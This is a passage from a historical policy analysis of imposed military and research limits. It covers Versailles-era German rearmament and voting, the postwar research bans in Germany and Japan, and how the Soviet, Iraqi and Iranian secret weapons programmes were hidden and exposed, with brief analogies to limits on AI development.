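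Threats had worked against Germany, but the Allies lacked a response they were willing to keep using. The ban on the militias came in May 1921, the same month as an Allied ultimatum that threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. In January 1925 the Allies refused to withdraw their troops from the Cologne area on schedule because Germany had not disarmed properly, and over the following year Germany gave way on many of the disputed points. But the most forceful measure, the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr in January 1923, was a response to unpaid reparations, and it made disarmament harder to check because the Allies stopped military inspections when the troops went in. When the German chancellor, Wilhelm Marx, agreed in 1924 to let inspections resume, Time reported that he asked for a month's delay to let public anger subside, and for the general inventory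 of weapons to come as late as possible.

On 16 March 1935 Hitler told the ambassadors of Britain, France, Italy and Poland that Germany was reintroducing conscription and would build an army of 36 divisions. The Council of the League of Nations condemned this breach of the treaty a month later. Germany rejected the resolution, and the Council did nothing more. On 18 June, Britain signed a naval agreement that allowed Germany a fleet 35% as large as Britain's and a submarine force 45% as large, although the Treaty of Versailles banned German submarines. In March 1936 German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland, and the Allies again made no military response.

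The British had some reason to prefer a limit that Germany had accepted to a ban it was ignoring. But Germany's consent didn't make the limit hold once its government had decided to build a much larger fleet. Hitler renounced the naval agreement in April 1939, less than four years after it was signed.

### Did the treaty win votes for the Nazis?

Almost every German party wanted to revise the treaty, so widespread dislike of it can't explain why the Nazi Party grew. The backlash claim requires evidence that the treaty moved voters towards politicians who promised to scrap it.

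Election results after the Ruhr occupation began are some evidence that harsh enforcement produced a burst of radical support that faded when the pressure eased. In May 1924, with French troops still there, a far-right list that included Hitler's followers won 6.5% of the vote. In December, after the hyperinflation had ended and a new reparations plan was in force, the same camp won 3%. In May 1928 the Nazi party won 2.6%. But the occupation also helped destroy the currency, so people who had lost their savings had reason to be angry about that as well as about the enforcement.

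German voters showed no strong desire to rearm in 1928. The Social Democrats came first in that year's election, with almost 30% of the vote, after campaigning for school meals instead of the first pocket battleship, which the treaty permitted.

Germans came closest to voting directly on the settlement in the referendum of 22 December 1929 on the Young Plan, which lowered Germany's annual reparations but extended them until 1988. Alfred Hugenberg, a press owner who led the main nationalist party, joined with Hitler and a veterans' league to propose a "Freedom Law". It would have rejected German responsibility for the war, stopped reparations, and made it treason for ministers to sign agreements to pay them. Their petition got just over the 10% of the electorate needed to force a vote. The law needed the votes of half the electorate to pass, and 5.8 million people, about 14%, voted for it.

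The result understates hostility to reparations, because many conservatives who disliked the Young Plan also disliked the idea of jailing ministers, and opponents of the law mostly stayed at home. It is a fair measure of how many people would turn out for open defiance, about one in seven. The campaign gave Hitler respectable allies and space in Hugenberg's newspapers. It is hard to say how many votes that brought him, because the next national election took place nine months later, during a slump.

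| Election | Nazi share of the vote | Average registered unemployment that year | State of the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | 2.6% | 1.4 million | Inspectors gone, Allied troops still in part of the Rhineland |
| September 1930 | 18.3% | 3.1 million | Last Allied troops had left in June |
| July 1932 | 37.3% | 5.6 million | Allies had in effect ended reparations three weeks earlier |
| November 1932 | 33.1% | 5.6 million | Unchanged |

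The Nazi vote rose with unemployment, even as the Allies eased the treaty's terms. If resentment had depended on the treaty's severity, the vote should have been highest in the early 1920s and then fallen. The treaty may still have contributed. Hitler told voters that Versailles and the politicians who complied with it had caused their poverty, and a grievance can last for years before it becomes politically useful. Each Allied concession may also have come too late to earn the moderates any credit. But under both explanations, the economic crisis was the main cause of the rise.

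### Depression, austerity and the banks

Economists have tried to separate the causes of the Nazis' rise by comparing places. *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) uses results from about a thousand districts and a hundred cities in the four elections between 1930 and 1933. Heinrich Brüning's government, and to some extent its successors, raised taxes and cut spending while the economy was shrinking. The Nazis did better where these measures hit harder, and death rates were also higher there. In an earlier working paper, the same economists estimated that each standard deviation of austerity added 2 to 5 percentage points to the Nazi vote. That is a sizeable part of the difference between districts, but a small part of the party's rise from 2.6% to 37.3% of the vote.

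The 1931 banking crisis increased support for the Nazis. Doerr, Gissler and colleagues (2022), in *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization*, traced which towns and firms depended on Danatbank, a large bank that collapsed that July. In more exposed towns, incomes fell further and the Nazi vote rose more. The effect was especially strong in towns with a history of antisemitism. Danatbank's head was Jewish, and Nazi propaganda blamed him for the collapse. Economic loss therefore pushed people towards the Nazis partly because propaganda told them whom to blame, and a resented treaty would work the same way.

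Neither study can measure the effect of Versailles, because both compare German districts and the treaty applied to all of them. Galofré Vilà and colleagues (2020) say in *Fiscal austerity and the rise of the Nazis* that the conditions arising from the treaty played an indisputably important role, alongside the Depression and unemployment.

*Right-Wing Political Extremism in the Great Depression* (de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke, 2012) compared elections in many countries between the wars and found that the Depression helped the far right more in countries that had lost the First World War. This suggests that defeat made a slump more dangerous. But there were only a few defeated countries, and most were also new democracies. All of them had also signed a harsh peace, so we can't separate the effect of losing the war from the effect of the peace terms.

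Some of the damage from austerity may also trace back to the settlement, because Brüning hoped, among other things, that severe austerity would convince the Allies that Germany could not pay reparations. Historians still argue over how much choice he had, since foreign lenders were unwilling to finance a deficit. Either way, this connection to the settlement is through reparations. There is far less evidence that the limits on the army's size or the ban on tanks, the clauses most like a restriction on AI, brought the Nazis many votes.

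The disarmament clauses also made it dangerous to speak openly about Germany's violations of them. The reaction to Scheidemann's speech of December 1926 was overwhelmingly hostile outside his own party, and the next cabinet was further to the right. In 1931 a court sentenced Carl von Ossietzky, the editor of a left-wing weekly, to 18 months in prison because his magazine had revealed secret military aviation work. The army's defenders could call its critics traitors, as governments under sanctions call their own critics, and in Germany this also protected the secret rearmament.

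### Too harsh, or too weakly enforced?

The British economist John Maynard Keynes advised his government at the peace conference but resigned in protest. In *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* (1919), he argued that the Allies were demanding several times what Germany could pay, and that trying to collect it would ruin all of central Europe. If the Allies deliberately impoverished the region, he wrote, "vengeance, I dare predict, will not limp." The book covers reparations, coal and trade, but hardly discusses disarmament.

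In *The Carthaginian Peace* (1946), the French economist Étienne Mantoux disputed Keynes's view that Germany could not afford to pay about 2 billion marks a year in reparations. He argued that Hitler's government had spent roughly seven times as much on arms in each year from 1933 to 1939. This does not settle whether Germany could have paid, because it paid its arms makers in its own currency but needed gold or foreign money to pay France. But it does show that Germany still had a great deal of industrial capacity and that the treaty had not crippled it.

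Sally Marks, an American historian, argued in *The Myths of Reparations* (1978) that Germany could have paid considerably more than it did and chose not to. The Allies set the total at 132 billion gold marks in 1921, but 82 billion of that was in bonds that they never seriously expected Germany to redeem and included mainly to show their own voters a large figure. Germany eventually paid perhaps 20 billion. Marks thought the Allies' real failure was their unwillingness to make Germany comply.

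These views lead to different predictions. If Keynes was right, radical support should rise when the Allies press harder and fall when they relent. The elections of 1924 fit this quite well, but those of 1930 and 1932 don't. If Mantoux and Marks were right, Germany should comply when it faces a credible threat and cheat more when the threat recedes. Germany's concessions in 1921 and 1925 fit this, as does its growing boldness in 1935 and 1936. Their view has more trouble explaining 1927 to 1933. The inspectors had left and Allied troops left in 1930, yet Germany had very few forbidden weapons when Hitler took office. The government lacked money and, for much of that time, the will to rearm. Large-scale rearmament began when a new government wanted it badly enough to hide billions in debt.

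A narrower version of the enforcement argument seems the most convincing. The secret schools and design offices gave Germany small numbers of pilots, tank officers and submarine designers. This shortened the time Germany needed to become a military power once Hitler decided to rearm, though it did not make Germany one by itself. At that point only outside force could have stopped it, and by 1935 many people in Britain shared Keynes's view that the treaty was unjust. It is hard to use troops to enforce a limit that the enforcers themselves think is unfair. So even if Keynes was wrong about much of the economics, his view may help explain the lack of enforcement that Mantoux and Marks complained of, and may even have helped cause it.

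Marks's argument also implies that the Allies should have made defeat unmistakable to ordinary Germans, most of whom had not seen foreign soldiers by the time the war ended in 1918. In 1945 the victors occupied the whole country.

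## Why did imposed limits hold in Germany and Japan after 1945?

After Germany surrendered in May 1945, the Allies governed it themselves and restricted its research as well as its weapons. The Treaty of Versailles had limited soldiers, ships and arms factories but contained very little about science. Law No. 25, which the American, British, French and Soviet commanders signed on 29 April 1946, set out what German laboratories could study. The American-led occupation of Japan issued similar orders. These controls are the closest historical precedent for a ban on research itself. No secret weapons programme like Germany's in the 1920s has come to light in either country, but most of the limits lasted less than ten years because the victors came to want both countries to rearm.

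### What Law No. 25 banned and licensed

The Control Council's law *Control of Scientific Research* (1946) separated applied research from fundamental research. Applied research included putting a discovery to industrial use, testing a prototype, and even improving a factory's existing process. Fundamental research meant exploratory work in search of new knowledge, principles or materials.

The law banned applied research that was mainly for military purposes or on any subject in its Schedule A. The Control Council's Schedule A covered nuclear physics, aerodynamics, aircraft engines, rockets, jet propulsion, gas turbines, shipbuilding, radar, remote control of missiles, electronic coding of messages and certain chemicals. Laboratories could study Schedule B subjects with written permission from the commander of their occupation zone. These included radio, television, electron tubes, ball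 bearings, industrial explosives, synthetic oil and synthetic rubber. Most had civilian uses, but the German war economy had also depended on them.

Fundamental research stayed mostly legal, even in nuclear physics. The law banned it if it was mainly military, or if it needed installations that would be valuable for military research because of their size or special construction. A theorist could therefore study the nucleus with pencil and paper but could not build a large reactor. Inspectors can see a reactor but not what a scientist hopes to learn. Proposals to limit AI by capping training compute rest on similar reasoning.

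Only authorised laboratories could do research. The Control Council required each one to send a technical report every four months, with enough data for a competent reader to check the results. The report had to list every problem under study, its possible uses, the person in charge, the money spent and where it came from. A yearly report covered the same work in plain language. Laboratories also had to register their technical staff and give written notice before starting fundamental research on a Schedule A subject. The law removed senior scientists who had been active Nazis, but past work on weapons alone was not a ground for dismissal. The head of each laboratory was personally responsible for compliance, and the Control Council set penalties ranging from prison to hard labour for life or, in serious cases, death.

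This was close to the milder of the policies under discussion, harsh as it sounds. According to Stamm-Kuhlmann's *Deutsche Forschung und internationale Integration 1945-1955*, British experts thought it impossible to monitor all German research. In November 1945 the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, proposed controlling only the fields known to be dangerous and allowing "free play" in the rest. Another British official objected that military scientists would keep in practice on peaceful inventions and "switch over to unpeaceful inventions the moment we leave Germany", and he wanted to bar them from science altogether. Stamm-Kuhlmann thinks this official was close to the truth, because peaceful and warlike research do not differ in kind.

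The British also worried about backlash. Hall (2019), in *Pushed into Pragmatism*, quotes a warning from September 1945 that a purely restrictive policy was likely to cause "unrest and rancour" among German scientists. There was some open resistance, though mainly to the removal of factories, which German workers opposed with go-slows and occasional sabotage.

### Aircraft, atoms and four cyclotrons

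General Douglas MacArthur ran the occupation of Japan from a headquarters known as SCAP, after his title, Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers. In its directive of 22 September, SCAP (1945) ordered every Japanese laboratory to stay open to inspection and to report monthly on its projects. It also banned all aircraft production and all research on separating uranium-235, the explosive material in the Hiroshima bomb.

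In November, an aviation order from SCAP (1945) dissolved the airlines and flying schools, required a register of pilots, engineers and researchers, and forbade anyone to teach aeronautics or own even a working model of an aircraft. Seven months later, SCAP (1946) narrowed the ban on teaching and research to work aimed at designing, making or operating aircraft. It also stopped Japanese from buying such services outside Japan, which would have covered arrangements like the German navy's design office in The Hague. As The Japan Times' *Up up and away* (2007) recounts, the ban on aviation, including research and manufacture, lasted throughout the occupation, until Japan regained its sovereignty in 1952.

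The occupiers' most drastic action against research was to destroy Japan's four cyclotrons, particle accelerators used to study atomic nuclei. According to Low (2006), in *Accelerators and politics in postwar Japan*, the physicist Yoshio Nishina asked in October 1945 for permission to run a cyclotron for research in biology, medicine, chemistry and metallurgy. The occupation authorities (SCAP) agreed, then consulted Washington and withdrew permission. On 24 November army engineers began dismantling Nishina's two cyclotrons in Tokyo and one each in Osaka and Kyoto. Low traces the order to the office of Leslie Groves, who had run the American atomic bomb project. Groves had asked a member of his staff to "secure" the machines, and somebody apparently took this to mean destroying them.

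The destruction of the cyclotrons embarrassed MacArthur's headquarters, which announced that a higher authority had given the order, according to the Nelson Evening Mail's *Destruction of Cyclotrons* (1945). Australia complained to Washington. In the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Australian Minister (Eggleston)*, Dean Acheson agreed that the Allies should preserve scientific equipment until they had settled reparations. Although Nishina had lost his machines after asking openly to use them, Low finds that other Japanese scientists reacted by avoiding suspect subjects.

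The nuclear ban then became stricter on paper. An American draft, the State-War-Navy Coordinating Committee's *Appendix “B” of SWNCC 52/23 as Approved December 6* (1946), would have allowed some fundamental atomic research, in almost the same words as Law No. 25. Australia, China, New Zealand, the Philippines and the Soviet Union opposed it in the Far Eastern Commission, the Allied body that set policy for Japan. The text that replaced it, which the Australian Embassy in Washington (1947) sent home, banned all atomic energy research, fundamental or applied. The Commission adopted the new text unanimously on 30 January 1947.

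The ban began to loosen in practice before the occupation ended. Ernest Lawrence, the American inventor of the cyclotron, visited Japan in 1951 and persuaded SCAP to let physicists build a small new one, which they finished in 1952.

### How much did the occupiers check?

The reporting system did operate. The CIA's *Research Establishments* lists a complete set of reports that laboratories in the American zone of Germany filed between 1946 and 1948. According to Hall, a Research Branch in the British zone looked for dangerous work and tried to stop scientists from leaving, especially for Soviet jobs.

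Supervision in Japan was lighter than the orders suggest. An internal memo attached to a May 1946 order from SCAP (1946) says there had been "no clear cut policy concerning research" and calls the monthly reports "of little value". The order replaced them with half-yearly reports. Staff sections divided the laboratories among themselves and approved projects after reading a report, making a visit, or both. SCAP (1949) later cut the reports to one a year, because Japanese scientists had cooperated so well that close surveillance was no longer necessary.

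That judgement is weak evidence of compliance because the officials who made it relied largely on what the scientists told them. The officials could easily have missed a few physicists doing forbidden calculations, though an aircraft factory or a uranium plant would have been much harder to miss in a poor country full of foreign troops.

Low reports that Nishina's was the only Japanese research programme that stopped because SCAP objected, and he had asked permission first. The most striking known breach in West Germany was a secret force that about 2,000 former officers, led by Albert Schnez, organised from 1949 to fight a Soviet invasion. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer learned of it in 1951 and seems to have let it continue. It became public only in 2014. The force resembled the Black Reichswehr, but it was preparing to fight a power that the Western Allies also feared.

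### Where the scientists went

The victors hired many of the people whose work they had banned. The United States brought over about 1,600 German specialists under a programme called Paperclip, and the Soviet Union took more than 2,000 in a single operation in October 1946. In 1947 the American general Lucius Clay wrote to Otto Hahn, the leading figure in German science, praising the unselfish search for truth. By then, Stamm-Kuhlmann points out, German experts were already building rockets and jet fighters for the great powers. The Allies also took patents, equipment and know-how as reparations, and each power tended to follow its own policy (Cassidy, 2019, *Technological reparations in the aftermath of World War II*).

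Some aircraft designers went abroad, including Kurt Tank, who built jets in Argentina and later India, and Willy Messerschmitt, who worked in Spain. German engineers had also gone abroad in the 1920s, but then an army at home was paying for their work and waiting to use it, and after 1945 there was no such army.

Several leading Japanese physicists spent time in the United States, including Ryôkichi Sagane, who stayed for more than five years. Nishina's old institute survived by making penicillin. Aircraft engineers moved into the car, scooter and railway industries. Tadanao Miki, who had designed a rocket-powered suicide aircraft for the navy, later helped design the first bullet train.

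This dispersal served what the British cabinet had wanted from industrial disarmament. According to a September 1945 policy statement that Hall quotes, disarmament would lengthen the time between the start of German rearmament and its completion, so that the Allies could act early and cheaply. In the 1920s Germany had kept small teams of specialists together so that it could rearm faster.

### Did the limits hold, or did the victors drop them?

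The Western powers loosened their controls on Germany in stages. When they allowed a West German government in 1949, they kept control of disarmament, related scientific research and civil aviation (Federal Register, 1949). The *Agreement concerning Industrial Controls* (UK Treaty Series, 1951) revised their limits on industry. A July 1951 letter from the American embassy in London, held in the CIA's files (CIA, 1951), passes on a professor's fear that nobody could control German science after a peace treaty, because West Germany's constitution guaranteed freedom of research.

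By then the Korean War had convinced Washington that it needed German soldiers. In October 1954 Adenauer promised that West Germany would not make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, as part of a settlement that gave it sovereignty and membership of NATO. The settlement took effect in May 1955, and the Military Security Board, which had supervised research for the Western Allies, closed. Stamm-Kuhlmann notes that former arms researchers went back to many of their old projects. West Germany planned an army of about half a million men, five times what Versailles had allowed.

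Japan's limits changed even sooner. Article 9 of its 1947 constitution, which American officials drafted, renounces war and says that Japan will never maintain land, sea or air forces. In July 1950, two weeks after the Korean War began, MacArthur told the Japanese government to create a "police reserve" of 75,000 men. The reserve became the Self-Defence Forces in 1954. Japanese governments have argued that Article 9 permits the minimum force needed for self-defence, and none has amended it. The United States wanted a larger army than Japan's prime minister, Shigeru Yoshida, was willing to raise.

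The complete ban on armed forces lasted ten years in West Germany and five in Japan, less than the sixteen years between the signing of the Treaty of Versailles and Hitler's open defiance of it. The victors renegotiated most of the limits before either country was strong enough to challenge them.

The renunciation of nuclear weapons has lasted much longer, though it was tested to some extent in 1957 and 1958, when the defence ministers of France, West Germany and Italy discussed making nuclear weapons together. Making them outside Germany could have kept to the wording of Adenauer's promise, but Charles de Gaulle ended the project when he came to power in France. West Germany ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975.

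In Japan, parts of the public came to defend the limits more firmly than the country that had imposed them. Low describes how residents of Tanashi, on the edge of Tokyo, protested in 1954 against plans for a nuclear physics institute there, after fallout from an American bomb test had contaminated a Japanese fishing boat. The town council voted 11 to 10 against the institute, partly because councillors did not trust the government to keep the research peaceful, although the institute's founders were campaigning for nuclear research without secrecy. In Germany in 1926, by contrast, a politician who exposed secret rearmament met intense hostility.

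### 1919 and 1945 compared

| Factor | Germany after 1919 | West Germany after 1945 | Japan after 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Mainly the Rhineland, until 1930 | The whole country, until 1955 | The whole country, until 1952 |
| Change of regime | A republic replaced the emperor, but the army command survived | Allies abolished the armed forces and approved a new constitution | Allies abolished the armed forces and drafted a new constitution |
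| Security guarantee | A treaty on the western borders from 1925, nothing in the east | NATO membership and American troops | A treaty with the United States and American troops |
| Economic recovery | A short boom on foreign loans, then depression | American aid, then rapid growth | American aid and Korean War orders, then rapid growth |
| Common enemy | None, and the Soviet Union helped Germany cheat | The Soviet Union | The Soviet Union and communist China |

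Every factor was more favourable after 1945, so comparing the two settlements can't show which factor mattered most. The factors also depended on one another. The occupation made the change of regime possible, and fear of the Soviet Union was a large part of why the United States offered aid and protection.

Events within each period give a little evidence about why limits held or failed. Economic recovery in the late 1920s and a guarantee of its western borders did not stop Germany's government from adopting the secret arms programme as official policy in 1928. The nuclear renunciations held after the occupations ended, so they did not depend on continued direct foreign rule, although some 200,000 American troops were still in Japan after 1952. East Germany also built no nuclear weapons, despite being poorer than West Germany and having no say in its alliance, but the Soviet garrison alone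 may explain that.

Stamm-Kuhlmann also contrasts how the victors treated German scientists after the two wars. After 1918 they shut Germans out of international scientific bodies, and many German professors responded with a defiant boycott of their own. After 1945 the British helped German scientists refound their societies and renew foreign contacts. This help may have made the research ban easier to bear, but it came at the same time as all the other changes.

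### A poor guide to undefeated powers?

A sceptic would say that these limits held because Germany and Japan had been completely defeated. Neither had an army or an independent government when the research bans began, and the occupiers could inspect a laboratory's accounts or shut the laboratory down. No state has that power over China or the United States. The rewards for complying also depended on defeat. An American security guarantee was worth a great deal to countries without forces of their own, but a state with nuclear weapons needs one much less.

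This objection is very hard to answer for the research bans, which ended when the occupations did, or earlier. The nuclear renunciations are better evidence that a limit can last when the restricted country gets something valuable in return. But Adenauer made his promise while foreign powers still held final authority over West Germany, and an end to that authority was part of what he asked for in return.

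## How have banned weapons programmes been hidden, and what exposed them?

The Allies who occupied Germany and Japan could enter any laboratory. No outsiders could do so in the Soviet Union, in Iraq before 1991 or in Iran, and all three countries built large secret programmes in fields that treaties banned or restricted. At first they were breaking treaties they had joined voluntarily. The UN Security Council later imposed further limits on Iraq and Iran. Outsiders took three to seventeen years to uncover the main parts of these programmes.

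### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature on 10 April 1972, forbids its members to develop, make or stockpile germ weapons. For two decades it was the only treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction (University of Maryland, 2013). But it gave nobody a right to inspect. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

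The Soviet government began breaking the convention almost as soon as it signed. In 1973 General V. I. Ogarkov set up a network of institutes to continue research on biological warfare, according to The Spectator (1993). The network, Biopreparat, posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. According to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology, the whole programme included five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and production plants, which worked under the cover of civilian ministries and the Academy of Sciences. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, later estimated that the network alone employed about 30,000 people.

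Vaccine research gave the institutes a plausible reason to own fermenters and dangerous microbes, and managers told their staff very little. Vladimir Pasechnik ran one of the four main institutes, in Leningrad. He said that nobody told him its purpose directly and that he worked out the programme's aims from top-secret documents. He learned that the work broke a treaty only after he had left the country, so he could not have reported the violation while he worked there.

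The first strong clue came from an accident in April 1979, when an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals. A military biological facility stood just upwind of the affected neighbourhood, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. People can catch anthrax from infected animals, and some American scientists found the explanation credible for years. The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union in 1980 but could not send anyone to check. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that the military had been responsible. American and Russian researchers later showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility on a single day.

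Western governments therefore had good reason to suspect the programme six years after it began, but they had little idea of its size until Pasechnik defected in October 1989. He described a programme ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Alibek defected three years later and added detail. Defectors may exaggerate to please their hosts, but the two accounts broadly agreed, and Yeltsin's government admitted that the programme had existed.

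Exposure didn't end the programme at once. Britain and the United States confronted the Soviet leadership in 1990 but kept the matter from the public, much as the Allies had withheld the inspectors' final report on Germany in 1927. Yeltsin ordered the work to stop in April 1992, nearly two decades after it had begun.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that French companies were completing at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Saddam Hussein's government then started a secret programme to enrich uranium. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, and a bomb normally needs about 90%. Enrichment is easier to hide than a large reactor because engineers can do it in ordinary-looking industrial buildings. Iraq relied mainly on calutrons, machines that separate isotopes with huge magnets. The United States had used them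 during the Second World War and then abandoned them as wasteful, so few people expected anyone to build them again.

Throughout the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, sent inspectors to Tuwaitha in Iraq about twice a year to check that the state had not diverted nuclear material to weapons. These checks, known as safeguards, covered only the material and buildings that Iraq had declared, and Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment in other buildings on the same site. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) says that the safeguards system largely missed the programme. Intelligence agencies did little better. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list, and inspectors later identified more than twenty.

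Inspectors gained new powers after Iraq's defeat, when the Security Council ordered the country to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and let UN teams search anywhere. An Iraqi engineer who defected that spring told American officials about the calutrons. In June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying the machines away while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. In September, inspectors seized papers on bomb design from a building in Baghdad, and Iraqi guards held the inspectors in a car park for four days, trying to get the papers back. By then the enrichment programme was ten years old, but it had produced far less enriched uranium than a bomb requires.

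Iraq went on hiding what the inspectors had missed. In early 1995 the inspectors found from suppliers' records that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria. This was far more than its hospitals could use. In July Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons agents. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of his weapons industries, fled to Jordan. Iraqi officials guessed what he would say, so they led the inspectors to a chicken farm full of documents and blamed Kamel for hiding them. They also admitted to a crash programme in 1990 to make a single bomb from safeguarded reactor fuel, including the uranium France had supplied for Osirak.

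Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons in 1991, but this got much less attention. After the American-led invasion of 2003, more than a thousand people in the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and reached much the same conclusion. The group reported in 2004 that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991 and that Iraq had no active programme to replace it, though Saddam had hoped to resume work once sanctions were gone.

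### Did the Osirak raid delay Iraq's bomb?

Supporters of the raid argue that without it Saddam might have had nuclear weapons when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. This was long the conventional view, and Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the Gulf War, thanked the former commander of Israel's air force for making his job easier. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, the political scientist Dan Reiter doubts that the raid delayed Iraq much. He argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, that others would probably have noticed if Iraq had tried, and that the attack may have made Saddam more determined to get a bomb.

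The Norwegian historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer went further in *Revisiting Osirak*, using new Iraqi sources and interviews with scientists from the programme. She concludes that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Despite gross inefficiency, she writes, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later. According to a summary of her research from Harvard's Belfer Center, Iraq had meant Osirak to give its scientists experience they could later use at a bigger reactor outside safeguards.

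The most quoted figures for the programme's growth come from Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who left the country in 1994. He told CNN in 2003 that Iraq had 400 scientists and technicians and had invested $400 million before the raid, and that afterwards it had 7,000 people and had invested $10 billion. But Hamza is a doubtful witness. In 2002 he told the US Senate that Iraq could have enough material for three bombs by 2005, when it had no nuclear programme. The comparison is also uneven, because the later totals cover a decade's work. The figures suggest that the effort became much larger, but they are not reliable enough to show by how much.

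It is impossible to know how much of this growth the raid caused, because Saddam already had other reasons to want a bomb. Hal Brands and David Palkki, who studied captured Iraqi records, found that he was talking in the late 1970s about how a nuclear weapon would help him fight Israel. Iraq had also been at war with Iran since September 1980. Saddam may have lacked an organised programme in 1981, but he could have started one later even without the raid.

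The two sides disagree mainly about how soon Saddam would have ordered a bomb if Osirak had survived. If he would have done so within a few years, the raid deprived him of a useful training ground and probably delayed him. But if he would have let the effort drift, the raid led to a focused programme that he would otherwise not have had. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence on the state of the effort before 1981 makes drift more likely, though it doesn't rule out an early order. Either way, outsiders could see less after the raid, because French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have been at Osirak regularly but had no access to the calutron plants. A state that bombed a rival's data centres would also risk driving the rival's AI development into places that outsiders couldn't observe.

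The result of an attack also depends on its timing. The Belfer Center's summary distinguishes attacks on a research reactor early in a state's effort from attacks on a more advanced programme. An early strike destroys equipment the target can do without and leaves its scientists free to start again. Israel and the United States attacked Iran's programme at a much later stage.

### Iran's hidden plants and the strikes of 2025

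Iran began working on uranium enrichment in 1985. It bought designs and parts for centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group announced at a press conference that Iran was building a secret plant at Natanz, in central Iran. The plant was designed for some 50,000 centrifuges. Western intelligence services probably already knew about it and may have been the group's source.

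Iran's secrecy about Natanz was partly lawful. Under the rules that then applied to Iran, a state normally had to give the IAEA design information only 180 days before it brought nuclear material into a new plant, and Natanz was still under construction. But Iran did break the rules by failing to tell the agency that it had imported uranium and used it to test centrifuges. In 2003 Iran accepted a stricter rule, modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to report a new plant as soon as it decides to build one.

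In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed a second Iranian enrichment plant, at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Iran had written to the IAEA about it a few days earlier, apparently because it knew that they had found out. The plant was meant to hold about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for about one bomb a year. Western intelligence agencies had been watching the site for several years before the IAEA and the public learned of it.

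Mohammad Eslami, who heads Iran's nuclear organisation, says instead that Iran put sites underground because the United States and Israel were threatening to attack them, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). That explains why Iran built inside a mountain, but not why it failed to tell the inspectors what was there.

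A 2015 deal gave inspectors much wider access in Iran in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the rule on new plants and the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors have not seen Iran's centrifuge workshops since then and cannot say how many centrifuges it has.

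On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations because it had failed to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Western officials suspect that uranium traces from these sites are evidence of a secret weapons programme that ran until 2003, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear 'non-compliance'*. Iran denies ever having sought a bomb. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June.

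Before the strikes, the IAEA put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. By June 2026, the agency could give no information on the size or whereabouts of any of Iran's enriched uranium. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the agency believes that more than 200 kilograms of the 60% material remain at one site, but it can't inspect the site. Iran had also declared a fourth enrichment plant, but inspectors cancelled their planned visit when the bombing started and still don't know exactly where the plant is.

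| Date | What happened to inspectors' access |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Iran passes a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA |
| September 2025 | Iran and the IAEA agree in Cairo on how inspections could resume |
| November 2025 | The IAEA's board demands an account of the uranium, and Iran cancels the Cairo agreement the same day |
| February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack again, and the IAEA stops its checks |
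| June 2026 | Inspectors visit the Bushehr power station, their only visit to a declared site that spring |
| September 2026 | Inspectors return to Bushehr, and the board reports Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3 |
| November 2026 | Iran refuses access to the bombed sites until the war has ended for good |

The vote in September is unlikely to lead to action, because Russia and China opposed it and can veto any Security Council resolution. Two weeks later Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said that his country would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). In a report of 13 November the IAEA suggested "incremental steps" towards the return of inspectors, and repeated that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted material (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take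 'steps' towards inspections*). At the board's meeting on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Ten days later Eslami said that the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks. By the start of December inspectors had been shut out of the bombed sites for more than seventeen months.

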